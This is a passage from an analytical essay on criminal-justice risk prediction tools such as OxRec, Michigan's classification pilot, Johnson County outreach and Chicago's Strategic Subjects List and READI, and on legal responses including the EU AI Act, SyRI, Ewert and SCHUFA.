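A dynamic factor is only useful if the agency measures it as the model requires. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, shows that agencies can fall far short of this. In 2018, Dutch probation services began using OxRec, a formula that predicts reoffending within two years. They consider its results when advising courts on matters such as treatment orders and bans from certain places.

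The inspectorate found that the software had swapped the formulas for people who had and had not been in custody. It also used the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. Both mistakes had been there since the launch, so the predicted probabilities had never been correct.

The inspectorate ran the possible combinations of answers through both the faulty and the intended calculation. The faulty one put 21 per cent of combinations in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, about two thirds of them too low. For violent reoffending, it put 6 per cent in the wrong category. A press release, Inspectie JenV's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives a figure of about a quarter of recommendations. Some combinations of answers are much more common than others, so the share of real defendants put in the wrong category could be higher or lower than in the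 simulation. The inspectorate did not examine how far the wrong scores changed advice or sentences.

OxRec would have had other problems even with correct code. Its weights come from Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009, and the Dutch probation services define 11 of its 13 inputs differently from the developers. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while Dutch staff also count volunteering and looking after children. A volunteer without paid work therefore has an employment need under the Swedish definition but not the Dutch one, although the weight for employment is the same. The services left out migration background by giving everyone 30.75 per cent of its weight, the proportion of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. They left out severe mental illness by scoring everyone as not having it, so people with psychosis get scores that are too low. OxRec's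 AUC was 0.68 in a Dutch validation study, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

OxRec also uses income and a score for the person's neighbourhood, which the inspectorate considers a possible source of discrimination against people with a migration background. Income is classed as dynamic because it can change, but a probation officer can rarely raise it, so a low income counts against the person much as a static factor would.

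Human oversight did not catch the errors. Staff made the final decision on each assessment, but an internal podcast told them that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, and nobody taught them enough about the formula to recognise a doubtful result. The probation services have since paused OxRec and intend to use it again once it is fixed.

### Michigan's pilot

On 1 December 2026 Michigan began testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels in selected men's prisons. The state's corrections department developed it with Recidiviz, a technology non-profit. According to WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the department expects the system to predict future violence about 30 per cent more accurately, and to update classifications as new data arrive instead of on a fixed schedule.

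The department has reason to look for something better. CBS News (2026) reports that assaults on its employees rose from 299 in 2024 to 355 in 2025, and that the officers' union has complained about, among other things, how the prisons classify people. But the announcement doesn't explain how the department calculated the 30 per cent. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) notes that the announcement also leaves out which facts the system uses, whether staff can overrule it and how anyone will check it for bias.

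Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) describes the aim as cutting the risk of violence by 30 per cent. The department made a different claim, but the mistake is understandable because people tend to assume that better forecasts of violence reduce it. Whether they do depends on how the higher security levels affect the people placed in them.

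Prisoners at every level in Michigan can take part in violence prevention programmes, but those at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education. Hakim Crampton of Citizens for Prison Reform, an advocacy group, told Daily Press that this is backwards, because the people with the most restrictive classification get the fewest programmes. If the programmes reduce violence, prisoners with high scores have less access to something that might have lowered their scores. Crampton also described a young man the state denied parole because it had classified him as a gang member. A later review found that he had left the gang years before, and he then joined a programme and went home.

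Frequent updates could help someone like him if the system records leaving a gang as readily as joining one. The department plans to evaluate the tool before using it more widely. Comparing its predictions with later assaults would show how accurate they are. To find out whether the tool has made the prisons safer, the department would have to compare assaults in the pilot prisons with those in similar prisons that kept the old system.

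## Johnson County and Chicago: using predictions to offer help

A high RisCanvi score can help a prisoner in one decision and harm the same prisoner in another. In the Johnson County, Kansas, programme, a mental health team only tried to contact people with high scores. People could ignore the call, and nobody went to jail for it. If legitimacy depends mainly on what an institution does with a prediction, a programme like this should be much easier to defend than COMPAS or the PSA.

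### Who gets a call

Johnson County includes many suburbs of Kansas City. Its mental health centre usually met people after something had already gone wrong, for instance after a police or ambulance call, or when they entered jail and answered a screening questionnaire. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to reach people earlier. The centre's crisis team had time to contact about 100 more people a month, so the county worked with university researchers on a model to choose them.

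The county linked records from the mental health centre, the jail, the ambulance service, the health department and the police in its two largest cities, matching people by details such as name, date of birth and social security number. By January 2021 the data covered almost 1.5 million people, whether or not they had ever lived in the county. The county removed the identifying details before passing the records to the researchers.

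At any one time, about 27,000 people had left the jail within the past three years and were not back in it. The researchers developed the model on these people, then narrowed the group to the roughly 8,000 who lived in the county and showed some sign of mental health need. The sign could be contact with the centre, an answer to a jail questionnaire, or an ambulance crew's note mentioning drugs or psychiatric problems.

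The model predicted who would return to jail within a year because of a new arrest or a warrant. Jail bookings are a poor measure of crime, but the county wanted to keep people out of jail, so the target variable was unusually close to the outcome the county wanted to prevent.

In the final year of past data, 82 of the 100 people whom the model ranked highest returned to jail. Ranking people by how often they had entered jail in the previous year worked nearly as well. The model did 12 per cent better, which implies that about 73 of the top 100 people in the simpler ranking returned to jail.

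Among people who later returned to jail, white people were also 50 per cent more likely than everyone else to be in the model's top 100. When a high score brings help, people lose out if the model misses them, whereas critics of COMPAS worry about people wrongly labelled high risk. Rodolfa and colleagues found that separate cut-offs for each group could close the gap without making the list less accurate.

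### Why the trial included people at low risk

A list of people likely to return to jail doesn't show whom a phone call would help. Rodolfa and colleagues started from the hypothesis that people at the highest risk might need more than the crisis team could give, and that people at moderate risk would benefit more. The City University of New York's reminders had followed that pattern, doing least for the students least likely to apply for aid.

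They therefore designed a trial to test the predictions and the outreach together. A computer randomly assigned each eligible person, once, to the outreach group or the control group. Each month, from May 2019 to January 2020, the researchers drew 100 names from each group:

- 40 from the high-risk tier, chosen at random from the 50 people with the highest scores in that group
- 40 chosen at random from the middle fifth of scores
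- 20 chosen at random from the lowest two fifths

The crisis team received the 100 names from the outreach group without knowing anyone's tier or rank, so staff couldn't try harder with the people they thought most at risk. They phoned people first and then visited their homes, until the pandemic forced them to replace the visits with letters.

In each tier, the difference between the two groups shows the effect of the outreach. The control group gets no extra outreach, so it also provides a fair test of the predictions. If the county had called only the 100 people with the highest scores every month, it could not have tested the outreach or the predictions. Successful outreach would have kept people out of jail and made the predictions look wrong, and the county would not have learned how calls affect people with lower scores.

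Rodolfa and colleagues compared everyone assigned to outreach, including people who had moved or refused to talk, with everyone in the control group. The results therefore measure the effect of trying to contact someone, which is probably smaller than the effect of a conversation. A county that runs such a programme permanently will also fail to speak to some people.

The paper gives two different sample sizes. The text mentions 3,221 people, including 1,009 in the high-risk tier, but the groups in the table add up to 1,523, including 508 in that tier. The smaller figure must be the right one for the results. Nine monthly lists of 100 names for each group have room for at most 1,800 people, and some people appeared twice. The published uncertainty points the same way. About half of the high-risk tier returned to jail, so with 232 people in the control group and 276 in the outreach group,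 the standard error of the difference should be about

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1}{232} + \frac{1}{276}\right)} \approx 0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points, exactly as published. With 1,009 people it would be about 3.1 points.

### What the outreach changed

In the high-risk tier, 51 per cent of the control group returned to jail within a year. The table shows how the outreach group differed, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

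| Within a year, high-risk tier | Control group | Effect of outreach | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the centre's services | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 |
| Entered one of its programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 |
| Had an ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 |
| Returned to jail | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 |
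| Days in the county jail | 44.1 | −11.8 | −25.1 to +1.5 |

The outreach clearly led more people to use the centre's services, and that result would hold after a strict correction for testing six outcomes. None of the other five results is clear on its own. The estimates for arrests and jail days are each about a quarter below the control group's figure, which is a large enough difference to matter if they are right. But the trial is also compatible with no effect on either, and the number of people who returned to jail barely changed. The count of jail days also excludes time in state prison.

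The pandemic makes the results harder to interpret. Jail bookings fell by about 40 per cent, so there were fewer for the outreach to prevent. Most effects looked larger among people with at least six months of results before the pandemic, but that group was too small to draw a firm conclusion.

Rodolfa and colleagues report results for the lower tiers in charts and text, without a table of estimates. More people in the outreach group used the centre's services in every tier, with the largest increase in the top tier. Ambulance calls were also lower in every tier, by about three points in both the high and middle tiers. When the researchers combined those two tiers, they estimated a fall of 2.7 points, with a 12 per cent chance of a difference at least that large if outreach had no effect. Arrests, returns to jail and jail days changed little in the lower tiers, and not always in the same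 direction.

Rodolfa and colleagues conclude that outreach worked best for people at the highest risk, contrary to their hypothesis. The pattern of results supports this, but they don't report testing whether the effects differed between tiers, and the intervals are wide enough that some of the difference could be chance. The high-risk tier was also narrow, drawn each month from roughly the 100 highest scores among 8,000 people, so the trial provides little evidence about outreach to someone ranked 500th.

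Unlike most agencies that target people by risk, the county now has some evidence for doing so. It also had reason to think the model reached new people, because only 10 of the 100 people with the highest scores in January 2019 had contact with the centre in the following month. But the trial compared outreach with no outreach, and didn't compare the model's list with one based on recent jail bookings, so it can't show how much of the benefit depended on machine learning.

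### A list with no service attached

Chicago's police also began with a prediction, but they had no plan for using it. In 2013 the department and the Illinois Institute of Technology produced the Strategic Subjects List, which named people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. The first version estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim using only their links to earlier victims. A person had a direct link if the police had once arrested them together with someone who was later killed, and an indirect link if the police had arrested them with someone who had a direct link.

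The department put 426 people on the list and sent their names to district commanders, who were supposed to choose suitable interventions. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for RAND, a research organisation. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders accounted for their results. More than two thirds of the presentations never mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to visit the people on it or approach them if they came across them. Only one district's commander visited people at home, with a non-profit that arranged services, to warn them of the danger.

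Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with people who were not on it, weighting the second group to match the first on criminal records and links to victims. People on the list were about 50 per cent more likely to have a recorded encounter with an officer in the following year. They were no less likely to be shot or killed. Homicides in the city were falling, but the fall had begun before the list existed.

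People on the list were also 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as those in the comparison group. That estimate is based on nine people, and its standard error implies a range from about 1.2 to 6.7. The police suggested this was because officers looking for a suspect after a shooting had consulted the list. Saunders and colleagues found this more plausible than the list having caused shootings, though they couldn't rule out the latter. People weren't chosen for the list at random, and their risk scores were still somewhat higher than the comparison group's after weighting.

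If the police's explanation is right, a model built to find likely victims had become a source of suspects. Victims and offenders in gun violence are often the same people, but the model didn't distinguish people who threatened others from those who were only in danger. The list also included only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year, and more than 99 per cent of the people on it were not killed. The model's developers later reported much better results from a new version, in which 29 per cent of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

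Officials presented the list as a way to offer help. "We want to show them the carrot and the stick," the head of the city's violence reduction programme told The Verge, as quoted in an article collected by the AI Incident Database. But most people on the list in 2013 were offered no help. John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, told ABC7 Chicago that a reviewer of the study had found the lack of results unsurprising, because the police had only handed out a list.

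### Jobs and therapy for men at risk of being shot

A later programme, READI Chicago, combined a prediction with an offer to men of 18 months of paid work and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the thoughts that lead to violence and to practise other responses. The work included cleaning parks and packing food for charities, and participants had to attend therapy to keep their jobs. According to UChicago Crime Lab (2023), there was no evidence before the trial on whether combining work and therapy in this way reduced shootings and homicides.

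In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) randomly offered places in a programme to about half of 2,456 men from five neighbourhoods. More than a third of the men had already been shot, and over the next 20 months there were 11 shootings or killings for every 100 men who were not offered a place. Among those offered one, 55 per cent started the programme, about twice as many as the researchers had expected.

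The main outcome was an index that gave equal weight to three measures: being shot or killed, arrest for a shooting or homicide, and arrest for other serious violence. The offer lowered the index by 0.029 standard deviations. If it had no effect on men who never started, all of that change came from the 55 per cent who did:

$$\text{effect on participants} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{share who started}} = \frac{-0.029}{0.55} \approx -0.053.$$

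Chance could easily produce a change this small, so the trial did not show that READI reduced serious violence overall. That fits Stevenson's warning that such programmes rarely succeed in trials.

Looking at each measure separately, Bhatt and colleagues estimate in their revised results that participants had 65 per cent fewer arrests for shootings and homicides. But after correction for testing three measures, there was a 13 per cent chance of a difference this large if the programme had no effect. Participants were shot somewhat less often and arrested somewhat more often for other serious violence, but both estimates were too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

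Because shootings do so much harm, Bhatt and colleagues value the reduction in crime at between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, at least four times the programme's cost. That estimate depends heavily on rare events, since the whole control group had only about 32 arrests for shootings or homicides. But Chicago's police make an arrest in so few shootings that each prevented arrest may represent several prevented shootings.

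Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)* describes the results as an interim analysis. The 20 months mostly cover the period when men could still take part, so they don't show whether any benefit lasted.

### Found by an algorithm or by an outreach worker

READI recruited 1,232 of the men through an algorithm that used police records to predict who would be a victim of a violent gun crime, or arrested for one, within 18 months. Outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred another 878, and 346 were leaving jail or prison or on parole. Bhatt and colleagues used several methods to find out whether the men at highest risk would also respond best.

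| | Found by algorithm | Referred by outreach workers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted involvement in a violent gun crime | 14% | 9% |
| Actual involvement, control group | 17% | 14% |
| Shot or killed, per 100 men in the control group | 11 | 12 |
| Started the programme when offered a place | 37% | 78% |
| Arrests for shootings and homicides, participants | No clear change | 79% lower |
| Shootings and killings of participants | No clear change | 43% lower |

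The men referred by outreach workers had lower predicted risk than the men picked by the algorithm, but they were in about as much danger. At every level of predicted risk, the outreach workers' referrals were more involved in gun violence, so the outreach workers evidently knew things that police records did not contain. The algorithm couldn't score 161 of these referrals because the men had had too little recent contact with the police.

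The reductions among men referred by outreach workers remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The programme's effect on men referred by the algorithm is much less certain, partly because only 37 per cent of them started. Estimating the effect on those who started means dividing by that share, which nearly triples both the estimate and its margin of error, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit for them.

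Outreach workers were supposed to refer the men at highest risk, but they told the researchers that they also passed over men who weren't "ready", such as those intent on revenge. They were therefore choosing men partly by how much the programme was likely to help them. Yet the benefit appeared only among the quarter or so of their referrals who also had above-average risk scores. Men with equally high scores who were referred by the algorithm did not improve similarly. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the two methods may work better together than either does alone, but they present this finding as exploratory because it rests on a little over 200 men.

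Readiness may be only part of the explanation. Outreach workers already knew the men they referred, stayed in touch with them and helped settle their disputes, and those men also spent more hours in the programme. If that support made the difference, adding outreach workers would achieve more than improving the algorithm.

Choosing by readiness also has a moral drawback, because a man who is in great danger but doesn't trust the programme may never get an offer. An outreach worker's judgement can be as hard to challenge as a secret formula, and it may favour men the worker knows. READI partly avoided this problem by also using the algorithm, which led to offers for men no outreach worker had put forward.

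### Which objections survive

Offering help removes the objection from desert, because no one serves a longer sentence for a crime they haven't committed. It also makes errors less harmful. Saunders and colleagues point out that false positives matter less when the treatment is benign and cheap, but are a huge problem when it is invasive. Eighteen of the 100 people at the top of Johnson County's validation list did not return to jail within the year. A call from the crisis team would have offered them help they might not have needed, whereas a bail court using the same list might have detained them.

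This defence works only if the offer helps people, since an unhelpful offer can't justify collecting the data. Johnson County's outreach meets this condition for access to care, but not yet for keeping people out of jail. READI meets it for some participants. The first version of the Strategic Subjects List does not, because the people on it received more police attention and no measurable protection.

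People could refuse the help but not the scoring. In Johnson County, the safeguards that Rodolfa and colleagues describe are data agreements, secure servers and review by a university ethics board. None of these involves asking the people whose records the county linked. Consent to the offer can also be less free than it seems. People can barely refuse help that comes with a threat of jail. Someone with no other income may also find it hard to turn down a job that requires therapy, although they are still freer than a defendant whom a court orders into treatment.

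A person who calls an ambulance after an overdose probably doesn't expect the crew's notes to be linked to their arrest record in a county database, and might hesitate to call if they knew. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge that someone could identify people in the data even with names removed, because it contains so many facts about each person. The county also has to match the scores to names and addresses before anyone can call to offer help.

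Part of this intrusion may be unnecessary. The county could find most of the people likely to return by counting jail bookings, and it already asked people entering jail about their mental health. It could also ask them, before release, whether they would like a call. This approach would miss people whose problems appear only in ambulance or clinic records, and no one has tested how many. But an agency that wants to link the health records of a whole county should first show that a less intrusive method would help far fewer people.

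Even when a score is meant to help people, someone else might also use it for another purpose. Johnson County's model estimates who will be back in jail within a year, which would interest a prosecutor arguing against bail as much as a mental health worker. Chicago's list shows how easily a warning about possible victims can become a source of suspects. The ACLU of Illinois objected that the police would not disclose what put people on the list, and said that it was "not harmless". Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, explains that by then the score covered the chance of shooting someone as well as of being shot. A person who learned they had a high score would not know whether the police meant to protect them or watch them.

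The men READI tried to reach had reason to be wary. Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) interviewed participants for *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* and found that many had deeply distrusted anyone outside their immediate circle before they joined. READI used police data to find some of the men, but sent outreach workers from community organisations to make the offer. That probably made the offer easier to accept, but it gave the men no say over the use of their police records.

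Even a label used to offer help can affect how people treat the person who has it. During the Johnson County trial, the crisis team couldn't tell who was at high risk, because its list mixed all three tiers. If the county now contacts only the people with the highest scores, the staff will know that everyone on the list is predicted to go to jail. Adding some people at lower risk would hide who is at high risk, but would use calls that might do more good for other people.

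## How courts and legislators have answered

The law determines whether people can refuse a score or at least dispute it. Nobody in Johnson County could refuse one. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required only that judges be given a list of warnings. The European Union has gone further and banned one kind of prediction.

### The European ban on predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose, and bans a few uses completely. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned selling or using AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means any automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their health, finances or likely behaviour. The ban does not cover software that helps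 a human assess whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that the ban exists because people should answer for what they have done, not for what a system predicts from their profile. The ban thus reflects a moral objection as well as a complaint about errors, because it would apply even if the predictions were perfect.

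Much depends on the word "solely". The Commission says that other facts can take a system outside the ban, but only if they are real, substantial and meaningful. It gives three examples of systems that the ban would probably cover:

- Police predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.
- A tax authority looks for possible tax crimes using dual nationality, place of birth, number of children and inferred facts that are hard to verify.
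- Police score children partly on the risk levels of their parents, siblings and friends, then register them, check on them more often and refer them to youth care services.

The third example shows that the ban depends on what a prediction is based on, not what an agency does with it. The tool is still unlawful when it is used to refer a child to youth care. But a score based partly on past convictions can fall outside the ban even if it keeps someone in prison longer. Critics who worry most about punishment would have drawn the line differently. The European approach makes more sense if the main wrong is suspecting people because of who they are or whom they know.

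A neighbouring ban on social scoring covers scores that lead to harmful treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. It does not contain the word "solely", and according to the Commission it applies even when officials add their own assessment, as long as the AI score plays a sufficiently important role. A tool like Allegheny County's, which can lead to a home investigation partly because a parent once had mental health treatment, might raise questions under this ban. However, the ban isn't meant to affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and child protection could well be such a purpose.

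*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that each system needs its own assessment. About a year after the bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no regulator had announced any action under them.

### How existing tools would be classed

Reoffending tools that the ban does not cover are usually "high-risk", which gives their makers and users legal duties. Almost any risk score counts as profiling under the Act's broad definition, so a tool's classification depends on what the assessment uses besides profiling.

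| Type of tool | Probable class | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used on convicted people | High-risk | Whether the criminal record counts for enough |
| RisCanvi | High-risk | Whether it is an AI system at all |
| PSA score for a new arrest | High-risk | Whether a points checklist is an AI system |
| PSA score for missing court | Outside the crime prediction ban | Whether missing court is itself a crime |
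| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Outside the crime prediction ban | Whether the social scoring ban applies |

COMPAS is the harder of the first two to classify. The exception for assessing someone's involvement in a crime doesn't clearly cover it, because a conviction is a verifiable fact about a past crime, not the predicted one. But the Commission says the Act doesn't ban crime prediction as such, and it expects reoffending tools to be classed as high-risk if they use more than a profile. COMPAS uses past arrests, so it is probably high-risk. Its weights are secret, though, so nobody outside the company could check that the criminal record makes a substantial difference to the score.

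RisCanvi assesses convicted people, and prison staff contribute their own evaluation. Singh and Castillo treat it as high-risk, but it may not meet the definition of AI. In separate guidelines, also from February 2025, the Commission excludes some systems that rely on long-established methods such as logistic regression, which RisCanvi uses. If that exclusion applied, Catalonia would have fewer duties with its present formula than with CatBoost, the more complex replacement that its auditors recommended. An incentive to choose simple formulas may be welcome, since they predict about as well. But prisoners have the same reason to want their scores checked and documented, whichever method produces them.

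The Commission's guidelines also say that crime prediction systems bring opportunities for law enforcement, and a footnote gives OxRec as an example. A year later, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported errors in OxRec.

### Duties that have not yet begun

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works and test its accuracy. Agencies that use one must assign oversight to people who understand its limits and have the authority to overrule it or stop using it. Public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and a person affected by a decision can ask what role the system played. The Dutch probation services would have struggled to meet the oversight requirement, because their staff knew too little about OxRec to question it.

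These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, and the delay covers AI used in law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). People affected by systems already in use may have to wait longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make those systems comply.

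### SyRI: a fraud model that nobody could check

The Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a Dutch risk-scoring system, in February 2020, before the AI Act existed. Dutch law let public bodies use SyRI to pool 17 categories of data, including records of work, debts, benefits, housing and education. The software compared the data with a risk model and flagged people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, so that officials could investigate them. The authorities had used it only in districts they considered problem areas.

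A group of civil rights organisations, joined by a trade union and two writers, sued the state. The state refused to publish the risk model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but it struck down the SyRI legislation for violating the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The system was too opaque for anyone to check, and the people whose data it processed were not told about it. The court also saw a danger that the system would treat people unfairly because they were poor or had a migration background, which it couldn't rule out without seeing the model.

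The SyRI judgment gives legal force to something close to Lazar's publicity requirement. The state could not defend its model by asserting that it worked, and the claimants did not have to prove that it discriminated. The judges did not decide whether a risk flag counts as an automated decision. SyRI may not have been predictive optimisation in the strict sense, because it looked for fraud that had already happened and the judges could not establish whether it used machine learning. Nobody outside the government knew whether officials or data had determined the risk factors.

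### The childcare benefits affair

The best-known Dutch scandal involving an algorithm fits the definition of predictive optimisation even less well. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and told them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros each. Many went into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

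From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of being incorrect, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that using it was discriminatory. The model influenced decisions about individuals, but it estimated whether an application was already incorrect, so it predicted the future only in a loose sense.

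The model also caused only part of the harm. The authority pursued many parents because it suspected their childcare agency, not because of their own score. The repayment demands were so harsh because the law was interpreted to mean that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs had to return the whole benefit. Under that rule, a perfectly accurate model would have found more parents with small errors, and the demands would have ruined them too. The affair is strong evidence against harsh rules and the use of nationality as a warning sign, but weaker evidence against prediction.

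The Commission's example of a tax tool that uses dual nationality resembles this affair. But Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions of crime, and most mistakes on a benefits form are not crimes. For a benefits office, the relevant law would instead be the ban on social scoring or ordinary discrimination law.

### Ewert: a prison must test its tools

Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in Canadian federal prisons, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on people who were not Indigenous. Ewert argued that the service had no good reason to trust the results for an Indigenous prisoner like him.

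In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in part. A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about a prisoner is accurate. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might work less well for Indigenous people, but kept using them without researching whether they did. The majority held that this broke the law. Ewert had to prove only that the service had ignored a serious doubt, not that his scores were wrong.

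Ewert's constitutional claims failed because he had not shown that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, or that they had no rational connection to public safety. The judgment shows how much the burden of proof matters, because the same lack of research counted against the prison service under the statute and against Ewert under the constitution.

The court granted a modest remedy, declaring that the service had broken its duty but not ordering it to stop using the tools at once. To keep using them, the service had to study whether they worked differently across cultures, and it might have to change or abandon them depending on the result. The court thus accepted the objection that models are built on data from people unlike those they later score. The Wisconsin court, faced with the same problem in COMPAS, had required only a warning.

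### When a score counts as a decision

With some exceptions, European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by a machine. Agencies can often avoid this rule by having an official sign the decision. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people couldn't get an explanation from either party, because the lender wouldn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would say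 it hadn't made a decision.

If an exception allows such a decision, the person can generally ask for human review, give their side and challenge the result. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the same court ruled that people are also entitled to an explanation of how their data led to the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation, a recourse Eric Loomis did not have.

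The SCHUFA test depends on how much influence a score has, which is better than asking a judge to "consider" the score without "relying" on it. But it can still give odd results. Judges in Utah rejected most of the PSA's recommendations to release people, so the PSA would hardly count as the decision there. The same score could count as the decision in a county where judges nearly always followed it. A defendant can't know which applies without figures on how often officials disagree with the tool. The case matters more directly for welfare offices and universities than for criminal courts, because a separate EU directive covers data processing by police and prisons.

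That directive has a similar rule on automated decisions, and the court has been strict about human review in a related field. According to the European Commission, the court ruled in 2022 that when a system checks air passengers' data for signs of terrorism or serious crime, staff must review each match individually, using objective criteria, to catch false positives and discrimination.

### New proposals in Canada and the United States

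Canada's legislators have done less than its judges. *Law Commission pitches laws, frameworks for AI use in criminal justice* (So, 2026) quotes the Law Commission of Ontario's finding that no Canadian government has passed laws or regulations on the use of AI by police or criminal courts. In October 2026 the commission, which advises on law reform, published *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026), the final report of a project that began with issue papers in 2025. CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reports that the commission heard from more than 1,400 people.

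The Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Overview* sorts the commission's 29 recommendations into six groups. The recommendations include a provincial law, risk categories, a public registry of AI systems, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body. According to So, the law would open with a precautionary principle, and institutions would have to disclose the systems they use, assess their impact and audit them continuously.

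The commission also addresses the cost of challenging a system. It calls for more legal aid funding so that defence lawyers can respond to AI evidence, and for a specialist centre to train lawyers and support test cases. This would help because few defendants can afford a statistician, even if they have the right to challenge a system. The proposed rules of evidence concern material that AI has created or enhanced, so they may not cover a risk score at a bail hearing, which isn't offered as proof that a crime took place.

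In the United States, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) offers guidance rather than law. A task force convened by the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan policy organisation, published it in March. An agency works through five phases: readiness, classification of the system, procurement, implementation, and continued management and reassessment. The Council also supplies templates for written decisions, guidance for systems already in use and a protocol for prohibited systems, so it expects agencies to rule some tools out.

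In September 2026 the task force applied the framework to three hypothetical cases, which Roberts (2026) introduces in *Critical Case Studies*. One concerns software that classifies state prisoners, and the other two concern police reports and public defenders. The task force didn't approve or reject any product, reasoning that the same technology raises different questions depending on who uses it, on whom and for what purpose. COMPAS's move from treatment planning to sentencing supports that view. But an agency that wants to buy a tool can use this flexibility to reach the answer it prefers.

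Michigan, which supervises about 32,000 prisoners according to Cartwright, started its own pilot eleven weeks later. Nothing obliges Michigan to follow the framework, but an agency that did would have to write down its reasons for classifying and adopting such a system.

### Proof, effect and challenge

The laws, judgments and proposals differ in how much they ask of an agency before and after it uses a score.

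| | Must the agency justify the tool? | Must it show better outcomes? | Can people contest the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban | No justification allowed for covered tools | No | By complaint to a regulator |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, largely by assessing itself | No, but it must address accuracy and risks | By complaint, with a right to an explanation |
| SyRI | Yes, in a way others can check | Not decided | By challenging the law in court |
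| *Ewert* | Yes, once there is serious doubt | No, only that the tool is valid | By suing the prison service |
| SCHUFA | Yes, it needs a legal ground | No | Yes, including human review |
| Ontario proposals | Yes, through impact assessments and audits | Not expressly | Yes, with funded legal help |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Yes, but voluntarily | Left to the agency's monitoring | No new right |

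The burden of proof has moved some way towards the agency, as Wang and colleagues wanted. The law has hardly followed the critics on the points in the middle column. None of these measures clearly requires an agency to show that using a score reduces crime, protects children or helps anyone graduate. Dane County's PSA could have passed a test of documentation, accuracy and oversight without achieving any of the changes its promoters had hoped for.

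Courts can ask for such evidence under the European Convention, which allows a state to interfere with private life only if this is necessary for a legitimate aim. A state that pools people's records to prevent fraud or crime could hardly call this necessary if a field trial had shown that it prevented none. The Hague court didn't need this argument because SyRI's secrecy was enough to decide the case. Where there has been no field trial, judges would have to decide which side the lack of evidence counts against, as they did in *Ewert*.

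Courts also rule only on the disputes that someone brings, which is why *Loomis* left the question of equal protection undecided. A representative of the Ontario commission told Law360, in *Ontario AI legislation is in need of significant amendment, law commission says*, that criminal cases often depend on a narrow set of technical facts, so leaving regulation to judges would "cause a lot of problems".

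### Regulate or prohibit

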